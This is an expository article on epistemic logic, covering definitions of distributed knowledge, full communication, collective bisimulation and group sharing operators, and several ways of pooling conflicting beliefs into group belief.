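The model for Ann and Ben is finite but not distinguishing. It becomes distinguishing if we add a basic fact q, "Ann holds a 1". At (0, 0), Ann knows that q is false. Ben holds a 0, so he knows that the digits match if and only if q is false. Neither knows whether the digits match, but Ann's sentence and Ben's sentence together entail that they do.

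Van der Hoek and colleagues also argue that neither condition is enough alone. Their original counterexample is a finite model that is not distinguishing. Their other example is an infinite distinguishing model whose worlds are maximal consistent sets of sentences. They admit that the group's accessibility relation in this model may be smaller than the intersection of the members' relations. The example therefore does not show that full communication can fail in an infinite distinguishing model under the intersection definition.

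Gerbrandy generalised the result, as Roelofsen reports. Step 3 of the proof requires "if α and β, then φ" to be true only in the worlds that a or b considers possible. It is therefore enough if, at each world w, every agent has a sentence that separates the worlds this agent considers possible at w from the other worlds that anybody considers possible at w. Gerbrandy calls such models locally distinguishing. An example is a model that consists of two exact copies of the game with three cards, without any links between them. No sentence is true in a world and false in its copy, so the model is not distinguishing. But nobody in one copy considers any world in the other possible, so the players can still describe their information states well enough for the proof.

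Roelofsen starts from the diagnosis that an agent's information state may leave out worlds that fit everything the agent knows. Two conditions together prevent this:

- A model is saturated if, whenever a set of basic sentences is consistent with everything an agent knows at w, the agent considers some world possible at w where all the sentences in the set are true.
- A model is tight if, whenever everything an agent knows at w is true at some world of the model, the agent considers that world possible at w.

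Saturation ensures that there are enough worlds, and tightness ensures that the agents consider enough of them possible. All finite models are saturated, so the problem with the four-world model is that it is not tight. At w, agent a should consider y possible but does not.

Infinite models are not always saturated. Suppose an agent knows that a counter will stop but has no idea at which number, and the basic facts are "it stops at 1", "it stops at 2" and so on. No finite sentence built from these facts expresses that the counter will stop at some number. All the sentences the agent knows are therefore consistent with the counter never stopping, but the agent rules out every world in which it never stops.

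Roelofsen's proof that full communication holds in tight and saturated models is short:

1. Suppose that the pooled sentences of G at w do not entail φ. Then they are consistent with "not φ".
2. Choose any member a of G. By saturation, a considers some world v possible where all the pooled sentences are true and φ is false.
3. Everything that any member knows at w is among the pooled sentences and therefore true at v. By tightness, every member considers v possible.
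4. So v is in the intersection, and D_G φ is false at w.

This covers the theorem of 1995, because every finite distinguishing model is both saturated and tight. If such a model were not tight, some world v would fit everything an agent knows at a world w, but the agent would not consider v possible there. By saturation, the agent would consider possible some other world where exactly the same basic sentences are true as at v. No sentence would distinguish these two worlds, so the model would not be distinguishing.

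It also covers many infinite models. For example, if the language does not contain D_G, the model in the standard completeness proof, which has one world for each maximal consistent set of sentences, is saturated and distinguishing, and therefore tight.

Tightness and saturation are sufficient for full communication but not necessary. In the model with two copies of the card game, everything a player knows at a world in one copy is also true at the corresponding world in the other copy, but the player does not consider that other world possible. The model is therefore not tight, yet full communication holds.

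Roelofsen weakens one of Gerbrandy's conditions to find one that is both necessary and sufficient. Gerbrandy calls a model full if every set of sentences that is consistent with a group's pooled sentences is true at some world that all members consider possible. These sentences may also mention distributed knowledge. Roelofsen requires this only for single basic sentences and calls the resulting models full communication models.

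| Kind of model | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Finite and distinguishing | There are finitely many worlds, and some sentence tells any two of them apart |
| Locally distinguishing | Each agent can describe its information state well enough to separate it from the other worlds that somebody considers possible |
| Saturated and tight | Each agent's information state contains every world that fits the sentences the agent knows, and the model has enough such worlds |
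| Full | Any set of sentences consistent with the pooled sentences is true at some world that all members consider possible |
| Full communication model | Any single basic sentence consistent with the pooled sentences is true at some world that all members consider possible |

Full communication holds in exactly the full communication models. If the pooled sentences do not entail φ, then "not φ" is consistent with them. In a full communication model, "not φ" is then true at some world that all members consider possible, so φ is not distributed knowledge. In any other model, some sentence is consistent with the pooled sentences but false at every world that all members consider possible. Its negation is then distributed knowledge, but the pooled sentences do not entail it.

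This characterisation is exact, but it is little more than the principle of full communication stated in reverse, so it gives little help in checking whether a particular model satisfies the principle. Tightness and saturation explain more, because we can check them for one agent at a time.

### Comparing what groups can rule out

In the draft, Roelofsen also defends the intersection definition against the objection that it does not fit with bisimulation. A bisimulation compares only what individual agents consider possible. Roelofsen argues that if we are interested in groups, we should also compare what groups consider possible.

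A collective bisimulation pairs only worlds with the same basic facts. If it pairs world s with world t, then for every group, each world that all members consider possible at s must have a partner that all members consider possible at t, and vice versa. Groups with one member are included, so every collective bisimulation is also an ordinary bisimulation.

The same sentences are true at collectively bisimilar worlds, including sentences about distributed knowledge. The proof starts with the basic facts and works up to more complex sentences, so when it reaches D_G φ, we may assume that collectively bisimilar worlds agree on φ. Suppose that s and t are collectively bisimilar and that D_G φ is false at s. Then φ is false at some world that all members of G consider possible at s. This world is collectively bisimilar to one that they all consider possible at t. Since φ is false there too, D_G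 φ is false at t.

The world w in the four-world model and the world u in the merged model are bisimilar but not collectively bisimilar. In the merged model, both agents consider v possible at u, and p is false at v. In the four-world model, the only world that both agents consider possible at w is w itself, where p is true, so it cannot be matched with v.

Roelofsen also describes a game for comparing two worlds. One player, the spoiler, tries to show that the worlds differ, and the other, the duplicator, tries to show that they are alike. In each round, the spoiler chooses a group and one of the two current worlds, and moves from that world to one that all members of the group consider possible. The duplicator must then make a move for the same group from the other current world. The duplicator wins if the same basic facts hold in the two final worlds.

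Suppose they play one round, starting from w and u. The spoiler chooses the group of both agents and moves from u to v. The duplicator has to stay at w and loses, because p is true at w and false at v. If the spoiler could choose only single agents, the duplicator would always have a good reply. In general, if there are finitely many basic facts, the same sentences, including those about distributed knowledge, are true at two worlds exactly when the duplicator can win games of every finite length.

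Johan van Benthem had asked for a notion of bisimulation that matches distributed knowledge in this way, as the first in a list of open problems. Roelofsen gave one in *Distributed knowledge* (Roelofsen 2007), which also contains the characterisation of full communication. The later *Communication Pattern Logic* (2022), which describes who informs whom regardless of what they say, uses this notion to show that collectively bisimilar models remain so after the agents communicate.

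Collective bisimulation has an apparent defect, which Yanjing Wang pointed out to Roelofsen. In the four-world model, w and z are collectively bisimilar, and so are x and y, but merging each pair gives the two-world model, which is not collectively bisimilar to the original. We would normally expect to be able to merge equivalent worlds without changing anything important.

In Ann and Ben's case, however, this is not surprising. The language cannot express any difference between the situation in which both hold a 0 and the one in which both hold a 1. They can still be different situations, and Ann may be able to tell which one she is in.

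Roelofsen proves that if two worlds in full models are bisimilar, they are also collectively bisimilar. In these models, sentences about distributed knowledge can therefore distinguish only worlds that sentences about individual knowledge already distinguish.

### Sentences or information?

The intersection definition is the more common of the two, but logicians still use both. Galimullin and Kuijer explain the intuitive appeal of each. Suppose one agent can rule out a world s and another can rule out a world t, but no sentence tells s and t apart. If the agents can share only sentences, they cannot find out that neither s nor t is the actual world. But perhaps they can point at the worlds they consider impossible, speak a richer language or merge their databases. Under the intersection definition, it does not matter how they share their information, as long as they have it. Galimullin and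 Kuijer study twelve definitions, which differ in how the members share what they know, without trying to settle the dispute.

Roelofsen argues that the right definition depends on what the model is meant to represent. Suppose first that the accessibility relations represent only what agents can distinguish using sentences they know in the model's language. Then the four-world model is unacceptable, because agent a distinguishes w from y in it despite knowing exactly the same sentences in both. If we exclude such models, and those with too few worlds, the two definitions agree.

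The relations could instead represent everything the agents can distinguish, including worlds that feel different to an agent who cannot say how they differ. In that case, all models are acceptable, and the choice between the definitions depends on how the agents communicate. If they can use only the language of the model, Roelofsen recommends full communication. If they have a language for telling one another which worlds they can rule out, he recommends the intersection definition.

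This seems right as an account of what groups can find out by talking. For example, two devices might be able to exchange messages only in a fixed format that cannot report certain differences in their readings. An engineer working out what the devices can learn from each other's messages should not credit them with knowledge that depends on those differences.

It is less convincing as a reason to reject the intersection definition. Ann and Ben can show each other their cards, whatever language a logician uses to describe them. If we add the sentence "Ann holds a 1" to the language, the pair gains distributed knowledge of p under the full communication definition, though neither has learned anything and the cards are the same. An engineer who plans to send the raw readings of both devices to a central computer needs to know what those readings settle, not what the devices can express in messages.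 Halpern and Moses had in mind what the combined information settles when they described a group as a single agent with the joint view of all its members.

The objection that such knowledge is useless also depends on the purpose. It may be useless to members who cannot share it, but someone with access to all their information could still use it.

Both sides can keep inclusion and closure for basic sentences. If agent 1 knows φ and agent 2 knows that φ implies ψ, the pooled sentences include both and so entail ψ. The pair therefore has distributed knowledge of ψ under the full communication definition too.

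The dispute affects the claim that a group has distributed knowledge of exactly what its members' knowledge jointly implies. If this means what follows from the sentences the members know, the claim is true by definition for those who require full communication. Under the intersection definition, a group knows at least this much but may know more, as Ann and Ben do. One can still accept the claim under that definition if it is about what follows from the members' information. Ann's information excludes one of the two deals in which the digits differ, and Ben's excludes the other, so their combined information implies that the digits match, even if neither can say why.

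## What happens when members share, 2016 to 2026

Ann and Ben have no sentence for telling each other whether their digits match, but they could show each other their cards. The gossip example shows that even members who can share everything do not always come to know what was distributed knowledge among them.

The sentence "Bob loves Susan, and Alice does not know it" is true in s, the only world that both Alice and Charlie consider possible, so they have distributed knowledge of it. But Alice can never know it, because she would have to know that Bob loves Susan, which would make the sentence false. If Charlie tells her that Bob does not love Carol, she can work out that Bob loves Susan, and the sentence becomes false. Philosophers call sentences of this form Moore sentences, after G. E. Moore.

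The argument for closure leads to the same sentence:

1. Charlie knows that Bob does not love Carol.
2. Alice knows that if Bob does not love Carol, then he loves Susan and she does not know it.
3. By inclusion and closure, the two have distributed knowledge that Bob loves Susan and Alice does not know it.

The second premise is true because Alice knows that she does not know whom Bob loves. The conclusion is also true, but it does not mean that the two could both come to know this sentence by talking. Evaluating D_G φ does not change anyone's accessibility relation, so in s Alice still considers c possible and does not know that Bob loves Susan.

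D_G describes the situation before the members share anything. As Galimullin and Kuijer put it, the members can discover that φ was true before they combined their knowledge. In *Resolving Distributed Knowledge*, Ågotnes and Wáng (2016) use a Moore sentence to correct the common idea that a group has distributed knowledge of whatever its members could get to know by communicating. They find it more accurate to think of distributed knowledge as what a third party with access to the members' information would know. Halpern and Moses's wise man, for example, can know that Bob loves Susan and that Alice does not know it, but Alice herself cannot know both.

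A limited language does not explain this. The three worlds in the gossip example differ in their basic facts, so full communication holds, and Alice and Charlie can tell each other everything that matters.

### Resolution

Ågotnes and Wáng add an operator for the act of sharing. Res_G φ means that φ is true after the members of G have shared all their information with one another, which they call resolving the group's distributed knowledge. The update rule is:

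- For every member of G, replace the accessibility relation by the intersection of all members' relations.
- Leave the relations of all other agents as they are.

We then check whether φ is true at the same world in the new model. The rule does not specify how the members share, so it also covers Ann and Ben showing each other their cards.

In the muddy children example, the actual world is (1, 0, 1) and the father has not yet spoken. Children 1 and 3 step aside and tell each other everything they can see, while child 2 watches but hears nothing. Together, children 1 and 3 can see all three foreheads, so the intersection of their relations links every world only to itself.

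| | Before | After children 1 and 3 share |
|---|---|---|
| Child 1 considers possible | (1, 0, 1), (0, 0, 1) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Child 2 considers possible | (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 1) | (1, 0, 1), (1, 1, 1) |
| Child 3 considers possible | (1, 0, 1), (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |
| Worlds reachable by chains of all three children's links | 8 | 2 |

Child 2 still does not know whether their own forehead is muddy, but now knows that the other two know whether their own foreheads are. Child 2 learns this because the rule changes the relations at every world, including (1, 1, 1). The rule represents a situation in which everybody knows that the group is sharing, but outsiders do not learn what the members tell one another. Ågotnes and Wáng compare it to a meeting in a closed room.

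They also determine exactly which distributed knowledge can become common knowledge in this way:

Res_G C_G φ ↔ D_G Res_G φ

After sharing, all members of G have the same accessibility relation, so their distributed knowledge is also common knowledge, as it is for processors that share a single memory. Each member now considers possible only the worlds that all members considered possible before. So φ is common knowledge after sharing if and only if the group already had distributed knowledge that φ would be true after sharing. Sharing does not change basic facts, so a basic fact p becomes common knowledge if and only if D_G p held before. Alice and Charlie have distributed knowledge that the Moore sentence is true, but not that it will still be true after they talk.

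Further laws describe what a group H has after G has shared:

- If G and H have a member in common, Res_G D_H φ ↔ D_{G∪H} Res_G φ.
- If they do not, Res_G D_H φ ↔ D_H Res_G φ.

In the first case, the member that G and H share brings all of G's information to H. Applying these laws repeatedly moves Res_G inwards until it applies only to basic facts, where we can drop it. So in a language without common knowledge, every sentence about the results of sharing is equivalent to one that does not mention sharing.

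### Reading someone else's information

Resolution is always mutual, but information can also flow in one direction, for example when one person gains access to another's database. In *Learning What Others Know*, Baltag and Smets describe such events with a reading map α, which assigns to each agent i the set α(i) of agents whose information i reads. Everyone reads their own information, so i is always in α(i). The update replaces i's relation with the intersection of the old relations of all agents in α(i).

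It is common knowledge who reads whose information, but not what they read. The same rule applies whether or not the reader has permission, so a hacker who publicly boasts about a theft has the same effect on what people know as an owner who openly grants access.

*Comparing Knowledge* gives the example of a closed box with a penny and a quarter in it. Agent a knows which side of the penny is up, agent b knows which side of the quarter is up, and agent c knows whether the two coins match. In the world HT, the penny shows heads and the quarter tails. Suppose the actual world is HH. The table lists the worlds each agent considers possible after each of three reading actions.

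| Agent | At first | b shares with everyone | b shares only with a | a and b share with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | HH, HT | HH | HH | HH |
| b | HH, TH | HH, TH | HH, TH | HH |
| c | HH, TT | HH | HH, TT | HH, TT |

When b shares with everyone, a's new set is the intersection of {HH, HT} and {HH, TH}, and c's is the intersection of {HH, TT} and {HH, TH}. So a and c both learn the state of the box, and only b remains uncertain. The last column shows resolution, the special case where every member of a group reads every other member.

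One-way reading also differs from mutual exchange in its effect on Moore sentences, such as "Bob loves Susan and Alice does not know it." If Charlie reads Alice's information but she does not read his, he comes to know this sentence. After a mutual exchange the sentence is false, so neither of them knows it.

Two reading actions in a row always have the same effect as some single reading action, but two resolutions in a row do not always have the same effect as a single resolution. If a and b share with each other, and then b and c do, b and c have the information of all three, but a has only that of a and b. Sharing within a single group could not produce this result. The order also matters, because if b and c shared first, c would lack a's information.

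Common knowledge is harder to handle, because some members of a group may take part in the sharing while others do not. Ågotnes and Wáng propose an induction rule for such cases. Baltag and Smets think this rule is sound but too weak to prove everything it should. The rule requires a sentence to remain true along all the links that the members had before sharing, although sharing removes some of them. Baltag and Smets's own rule uses distributed knowledge in place of individual knowledge, so it considers only the links that remain. They also show that adding common distributed knowledge to the language makes such a rule unnecessary.

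### When outsiders do not notice

People often do not notice that others have been talking. Balbiani and colleagues begin with an example in which Anne knows p, Bill knows that p implies q, and Cath knows that they know these things. If Cath sees Anne and Bill sharing their knowledge, she knows afterwards that both of them know q. If they might have shared it without her noticing, she still considers it possible that Anne does not know q.

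Balbiani and colleagues keep the rule for resolution and change the definition of distributed knowledge. Agents may now be uncertain about both the facts and which groups have already shared. D_G φ requires φ to be true for every combination of a world and a history of sharing that no member can rule out.

The laws that connect resolution with distributed knowledge then fail. For example, a may know that b will know p if b and c share. But after they share, a does not know that b knows p, because a does not know that they have met. The law for groups with a common member also fails, because one of the members may have later met somebody else.

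Agents who all have everyone's information can still be uncertain about what the others know. Suppose that a, b and c share their information, then b, c and d, and then a, b and d. All four now have all the information, but c did not notice the last meeting. In one model, c does not know that a knows that d knows a fact p until a, b and c meet again. If everyone notices every meeting, then as soon as all four have all the information, it is common knowledge that they do.

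### Comparing what groups know

After member a has shared with everyone, all the others know at least as much as a. *Comparing Knowledge* examines this relation in general. A ⪯ B means that group A knows at least as much as group B, in the sense that B considers possible every world that A does. Equivalently, A would gain nothing by adding B's information.

In the box with two coins, any two agents together know more than the third, whichever world is actual. Now suppose somebody tells all three that at least one coin shows heads.

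| Actual world | a considers possible | b considers possible | Who knows more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TH | TH | HH, TH | a |
| HT | HH, HT | HT | b |
| HH | HH, HT | HH, TH | Neither |

In TH, a knows that she knows more than b. But b does not know this, because b considers HH possible, where neither knows more than the other. In HH, neither of them knows this, since each considers a world possible in which the other knows everything.

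If the accessibility relations are equivalence relations and group A knows at least as much as group B, then A has distributed knowledge that it does. When A's cell lies inside B's cell, each group's cell is the same at every world in A's cell, so the comparison has the same result there. B may not know this, just as someone may not know that a hacker has copied their data. If an agent c knows that agent b knows at least as much as c, this is common knowledge between them, because b knows whatever c knows.

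One side's advantage in knowledge may disappear when the same person helps both sides. In TH, a knows the state of the box and c does not, but if b joins each of them, both pairs know it.

### Sharing numbers

People often share data such as passwords or measurements. Suppose that a tells b a secret number, and c knows this but doesn't know the number. In each world, a has in effect told b a particular sentence, such as "the number is 7", but c has to allow for infinitely many such sentences. In *Group Knowledge of Hypothetical Values* (2025), Baltag and Smets therefore include variables in their models. An agent knows the value of a variable if it is the same in every world the agent considers possible, and a group has distributed knowledge of the value if it is the same in every world that all members consider possible.

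In one example, Alex, Bob and Daniela each have a natural number, possibly 0, and it is common knowledge that Daniela's number is the difference between the other two. Suppose Alex has 1, Bob has 2 and Daniela has 1.

1. Daniela shows Alex her number, and Bob sees her do it. Alex's new relation is the intersection of his relation and hers. He now knows that Bob has 0 or 2.
2. Alex says that he does not know Bob's number.
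3. Daniela shows Bob her number too. He now knows that Alex has 1 or 3.
4. Bob says that he does not know Alex's number.
5. Alex works out that Bob has 2. If Bob had 0, he would have known that Alex has 1.

When Daniela shows Alex her number, Alex then knows exactly what was already distributed knowledge between them. This does not include Bob's number, because their combined information leaves two possibilities for it. In step 5, Alex learns from Bob's answer, which depends on information that neither Alex nor Daniela had.

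Alex and Daniela do have distributed knowledge of what Bob's number must be if it is larger than Alex's. Baltag and Smets call this a hypothetical value and add an expression for it to the language. They need it because somebody might publicly announce the condition, here that Bob's number is larger. With this addition, they can again translate every sentence about the effects of sharing into one that does not mention sharing, and they prove that their axioms are complete.

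However, they wrongly claim at the end of the example that if Alex says he now knows Bob's number and Daniela then announces that hers is 1, everyone can infer that Alex has 1 and Bob has 2. Alex could also have 2 and Bob 3, since their answers would have been the same.

### Twelve definitions

Galimullin and Kuijer return to distributed knowledge as a claim about how things stood before any sharing. They ask what members would have to do to discover that φ was true, and vary four things:

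- The form of the information: members share sentences about facts and individual knowledge, or they share what they can rule out without using sentences.
- The amount: each member contributes one sentence or infinitely many.
- The order: members speak all at once or in turn. If they take turns, the sequence may also continue after infinitely many steps.
- Success: all members must learn φ, or one is enough.

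Members may contribute only what they know at the time, and everyone then discards the worlds where a contributed sentence was false. Some combinations make no sense, which leaves twelve definitions. Many of these are equivalent, so there are only five different notions. The table lists them from the most demanding to the least. If a group has distributed knowledge of something in one sense, it also has it in every sense listed below it.

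| What members share | Who must learn φ | Number of definitions | Does closure hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence each, at once or in turn | One or all | 4 | Yes |
| Infinitely many sentences, at once or in turn | All | 2 | Yes |
| Infinitely many sentences, at once or in turn | One | 2 | No |
| Sentences in a sequence that may continue after infinitely many steps | One or all | 2 | Yes |
| Everything they can rule out, without using sentences | One or all | 2 | Yes |

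#### One sentence each

The four definitions in which each member says one sentence are equivalent because members can state a conditional in advance. Suppose Bill says p, and Anne knows that p implies q but says something irrelevant. Then only Anne learns q. But she could have said "if p, then q" before Bill spoke, and then both would have learned q. In general, if one member learns φ from what everyone says, that member knew beforehand that if all those sentences are true, so is φ. By adding this conditional to their own sentence, they enable everyone to learn φ.

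The same method makes the order of speaking irrelevant. Suppose a second speaker says ψ and knows it only because the first has said χ. The second speaker already knew that χ implies ψ, and could have said so while the first was saying χ. Together, χ and "χ implies ψ" rule out the same worlds as χ and ψ. Both versions of the method assume that the listeners' own knowledge satisfies closure.

These four definitions are also equivalent to full communication. In one direction, if the members' pooled sentences entail φ, one sentence from each member is enough to entail it. This is because epistemic logic is compact, meaning that whenever a set of sentences entails φ, some finite number of them already do.

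In the other direction, suppose one sentence from each member is enough for everybody to learn φ. These sentences may not entail φ by themselves, because the members may also rely on other things they know. But every member knows that if all these sentences are true, so is φ. This conditional is also one of the pooled sentences, and together with the others it entails φ.

#### Infinite exchanges

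Agents can sometimes learn more by sharing infinitely many sentences than by sharing one each. Suppose that a and b each have an infinite sequence of digits, all of them 0, and r is "the two sequences are the same". The language has a sentence for each digit, but none that expresses how r depends on all of them. If each agent states every digit in its sequence, both learn r. If each shares only one sentence, that sentence can mention only finitely many digits, and the sequences might differ elsewhere. Compactness does not make a finite part of the list sufficient, because even the infinite list does not entail r. The agents can infer r from the infinite list only because they know what r means in this model.

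It can now matter who has to learn the fact. Suppose that the truth of r depends on whether the sequences differ in an even or an odd number of places, and that only b knows which of the two makes r true. In the actual world, r is true if the number is even. After they exchange their digits, b knows r, because the sequences differ in zero places, but a does not. The rule concerns infinitely many digits, so b has no sentence that states it. Taking turns does not help either, because at every step b has heard only finitely many digits and so does not yet know r and cannot tell a.

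If it is enough for one member to learn the fact, examples like this also violate closure. Suppose that t is another true sentence of the same kind, but only a knows the rule for t. After the exchange, b knows r and a knows t, so a also knows "if r, then r and t". The pair therefore has distributed knowledge of both r and this conditional. But nobody knows "r and t", so the pair does not have distributed knowledge of it, and closure fails for the same reason as it does for "someone knows".

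If the exchange can continue after infinitely many steps, b can say r once all the digits are known, and a learns it too. It therefore no longer matters whether one member or all must learn the fact. Galimullin and Kuijer also prove that such an exchange can achieve something no shorter one can. In their example, a knows infinitely many facts. From these, b and c can each work out further facts using a private rule that they cannot put into words. Until a has finished, b and c have nothing useful to say. They then state their results, also infinite in number, and nobody can tell whether a certain sentence z is true until they have finished. No conditional could replace the first part of this exchange, because it would need infinitely many antecedents.

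#### Why the intersection definition is the weakest

The intersection definition corresponds to members sharing their information without using sentences. They all end up with the same accessibility relation, so if one learns φ, they all do. If a group has distributed knowledge of φ in any of the other senses, it also has it under the intersection definition. To see why, take a world that all members consider possible at the start. The first speaker knows what they say, so it is true in that world, and nobody rules the world out. The same holds for every later speaker, however long the exchange lasts. So if some member eventually learns φ, φ is true in every world that all members considered possible at the start. The converse fails even for exchanges of unlimited length, since Ann and Ben cannot find out by talking whether their digits match.

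### What "pooled" presupposes

Under the intersection definition, a group has distributed knowledge of φ if someone with access to all the members' information could rule out every world where φ is false. The members do not need to share anything. If distributed knowledge instead means what the members would know after pooling their information, they must have access to one another's information, and φ must still be true afterwards. It then also matters whether access is mutual and whether outsiders notice the sharing. If the members can only talk, the definition must specify whether their language can express what they need to say and, in unusual infinite cases, how long they may talk.

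In the original argument for closure, each agent has to say only one sentence. If agent 1 knows a basic fact φ and agent 2 knows that φ implies another basic fact ψ, they can say so in either order or at the same time, and both then know ψ. They do not need infinite exchanges or access to anything they cannot put into words.

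## Conflicting beliefs and misleading evidence

So far the members' information has been true, and truths cannot contradict one another, so it was safe to credit a group with everything its members know. But beliefs can be false, and one member's beliefs can contradict another's. If one member believes φ and another believes "not φ", then by inclusion the group believes both, and by closure it believes a contradiction. An account of what such a group believes must therefore give up inclusion, closure or consistency.

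### An empty intersection

Logicians usually model belief as they do knowledge, but replace factivity with the weaker principle of consistency, under which nobody who believes φ also believes "not φ". The accessibility relation must then be serial, which means that it links every world to at least one world, but not necessarily to itself. The logic with consistency, closure and both introspection principles is called KD45. Distributed belief is still defined by intersecting the members' accessibility relations.

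In the gossip example, Bob loves Carol in world c, Susan in world s, and somebody else or nobody in world o. The actual world is s. Suppose Alice still believes that Bob loves Carol or Susan, but Charlie now believes that Bob loves neither. Charlie is right about Carol and wrong about Susan. Alice considers c and s possible, and Charlie considers only o possible. Each of them has consistent beliefs, but no world is possible according to both. This means no sentence is false in a world that both consider possible, so the pair has distributed belief in every sentence, including "Bob loves Susan" and "Bob does not love Susan". Adding members to the group cannot change this, because a new member can only rule out more worlds.

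Seriality, unlike reflexivity, does not guarantee that the members have any world in common. The introspection principles survive intersection because the conditions behind them require only that if certain links exist, a further link exists too. If all members share the first links, they also share the further one.

In *Group Belief*, Ågotnes and Wáng (2020) examine which properties of individual belief carry over to groups. When individual beliefs satisfy KD45, distributed belief need not be consistent, "everyone believes" loses both introspection principles, and common belief loses negative introspection. In *Common Belief Revisited*, Ågotnes (2026) shows that common belief also obeys two principles that earlier accounts missed. Ågotnes and Wáng conclude that what logicians call group belief is mostly not belief, if belief must have the properties it has in individuals.

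Ågotnes and Wáng also found a mistake in the 1995 edition of the textbook by Fagin and colleagues, which lists consistency among the axioms for distributed belief. Alice and Charlie are a counterexample. Ågotnes and Wáng remove this axiom for groups but keep it for individuals, and they prove the corrected system complete by unravelling and folding, as in the proof for knowledge.

Their operator satisfies inclusion and closure but not consistency. It correctly describes what follows from all the members' beliefs together, but when those beliefs conflict, it doesn't help anyone find out whom Bob loves. Other logicians have therefore changed the rule for pooling beliefs.

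### Consistent subgroups

To compare these rules, we add a third member, Diana, who believes only that Bob does not love Carol.

| Member | Belief | Worlds considered possible |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Bob loves Carol or Susan | c, s |
| Charlie | Bob loves neither | o |
| Diana | Bob does not love Carol | s, o |

In *Cautious Distributed Belief*, Lindqvist, Velázquez-Quesada and Ågotnes (2022) pool beliefs only within consistent subgroups. A subgroup is consistent if there is a world that all its members consider possible. It is maximally consistent if adding any other member of the group would make it inconsistent. A group has cautious distributed belief in φ if every maximally consistent subgroup has ordinary distributed belief in φ.

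The example has two such subgroups. Alice and Diana together consider only s possible, and Charlie and Diana together consider only o possible. The group therefore takes both s and o into account, and cautiously believes that Bob does not love Carol. It does not believe that he loves Carol or Susan, although Alice does, so inclusion fails. Closure holds because cautious belief still means truth in every world of a certain set. The group believes a contradiction only if every member does.

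A group's cautious belief may lack introspection even if every member's belief has it. Suppose that at world 1, agent a considers only world 2 possible and b only world 1. At world 2, a considers only world 2 possible and b only world 3. If φ is true in worlds 1 and 2 but false in world 3, the pair cautiously believes φ at world 1 but not at world 2. At world 1 the pair takes world 2 into account, so it does not believe that it believes φ. Introspection fails here because a is wrong about what b believes.

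*Variations on distributed belief* (Lindqvist, Velázquez-Quesada and Ågotnes, 2024) adds a bold version, which requires only that some maximally consistent subgroup believes φ. In the example, the group boldly believes that Bob loves Susan, because Alice and Diana do, and also that he loves neither woman, because Charlie and Diana do. It does not boldly believe the conjunction of the two, because no consistent subgroup believes it. Bold belief satisfies inclusion for members with consistent beliefs, but it fails closure for the same reason that "someone knows" does.

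If the members' beliefs are all true, the whole group is its only maximally consistent subgroup, and both versions coincide with ordinary distributed knowledge.

### Ranking the members

Cautious belief treats Charlie's mistake and Alice's correct belief alike. With some idea of who is more reliable, one can do better. Liau, in *A Modal Logic Framework for Multi-agent Belief Fusion*, starts with the most reliable agent and adds the others in order, as long as their beliefs are compatible with those already accepted. There are two rules for what to do when an agent's beliefs are not compatible:

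- Level cutting discards this agent's beliefs and those of everyone ranked lower.
- Level skipping discards only this agent's beliefs and goes on to the next.

Suppose that Alice ranks first, Charlie second and Diana third. Alice believes that Bob loves Carol or Susan, and Charlie's beliefs are incompatible with hers. Level cutting stops at Charlie, so the group believes only what Alice does. Level skipping ignores Charlie's beliefs but still uses Diana's, which rule out Carol, so the group correctly believes that Bob loves Susan. If Charlie ranks first, the group falsely believes under both rules that Bob loves neither.

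The reason for level cutting is that if one source is not good enough to accept, a less reliable source is not either. This is very strict when the less reliable source contradicts none of the others. In one of Liau's examples, the first database contains p, the second q, the third "not both p and q", and the fourth r and s. Level cutting discards r and s because the third database conflicts with the first two, even though the fourth is not involved in the conflict.

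Both rules preserve consistency and closure, but they guarantee inclusion only for the agent at the top. Liau's language has an operator for each ranking, so one can also infer individual beliefs from merged ones. For example, if ranking agent 1 above agent 2 gives p, and the reverse ranking gives "not p", their beliefs must conflict. Each merged result then contains only the higher-ranked agent's beliefs, so agent 1 believes p and agent 2 believes "not p". If the agents had knowledge instead, every ranking would give their distributed knowledge.

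### Pooling sentences

All these rules accept or reject a member's beliefs as a whole. When Charlie is wrong about Susan, they also discard his belief about Carol. One can separate the two beliefs by starting from each agent's belief base, the set of sentences the agent explicitly believes. The base determines the accessibility relation, since an agent considers a world possible if every sentence in the base is true there. An agent can therefore rule out a world only through a sentence in the base, unlike Ann and Ben with their cards.

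*A Logic of Explicit and Implicit Distributed Belief* defines a group's explicit distributed belief as whatever is in the members' pooled belief bases, and its implicit distributed belief as whatever follows from them. Explicit belief satisfies inclusion for the sentences in the bases but not closure, so a group can explicitly believe two contradictory sentences without explicitly believing everything. Implicit belief satisfies closure but becomes inconsistent when the bases conflict.

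The paper therefore also considers a variant that preserves consistency. A natural way to do this is to take the maximal consistent subsets of the pooled sentences and accept what follows from each of them. Suppose that Charlie's base contains "Bob does not love Carol" and "Bob does not love Susan" as separate sentences. Diana's sentence is the same as one of these, so with Alice's "Bob loves Carol or Susan" the pool contains three different sentences. Any two of them are consistent, but all three together are not.

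- Without "Bob does not love Susan", only s is left.
- Without "Bob does not love Carol", only c is left.
- Without "Bob loves Carol or Susan", only o is left.

These subsets have no informative consequence in common, so the group believes nothing about whom Bob loves. Suppose instead that Charlie's base contains the single sentence "Bob loves neither Carol nor Susan". There are then only two maximal consistent subsets, one that leaves s and one that leaves o, and the group believes that Bob does not love Carol. The result depends on how Charlie's beliefs are written down, even though the two versions are equivalent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* contrasts this method with belief-merging operators, which always treat equivalent bases alike. It also points out that the method takes no account of how many members hold a belief. If three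 of four experts accept a claim about a vaccine and the fourth denies it, the claim may remain open.

Lorini and Rozplokhas (2025), in *Graded Distributed Belief*, take numbers into account. Every sentence in an agent's base has a weight, and a sentence's weight for a group is the sum of its weights for the members. A group believes φ with strength k if φ is true in every world where the group's false sentences have a total weight of at most k. This means that the group would still believe φ after losing any information with a total weight of at most k.

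Suppose all weights in the gossip example are 1 and Charlie has two separate sentences. "Bob does not love Carol" has weight 2 for the group, because both Charlie and Diana believe it. World c violates beliefs with a total weight of 2, while s and o each violate beliefs with a total weight of 1. Every world violates at least one belief, so at strength 0 the group believes everything. At strength 1, s and o remain, and the group believes that Bob does not love Carol. Inclusion holds for each strength separately, but Alice's belief has only strength 0, so it no longer counts at strength 1, where the group's beliefs become consistent.

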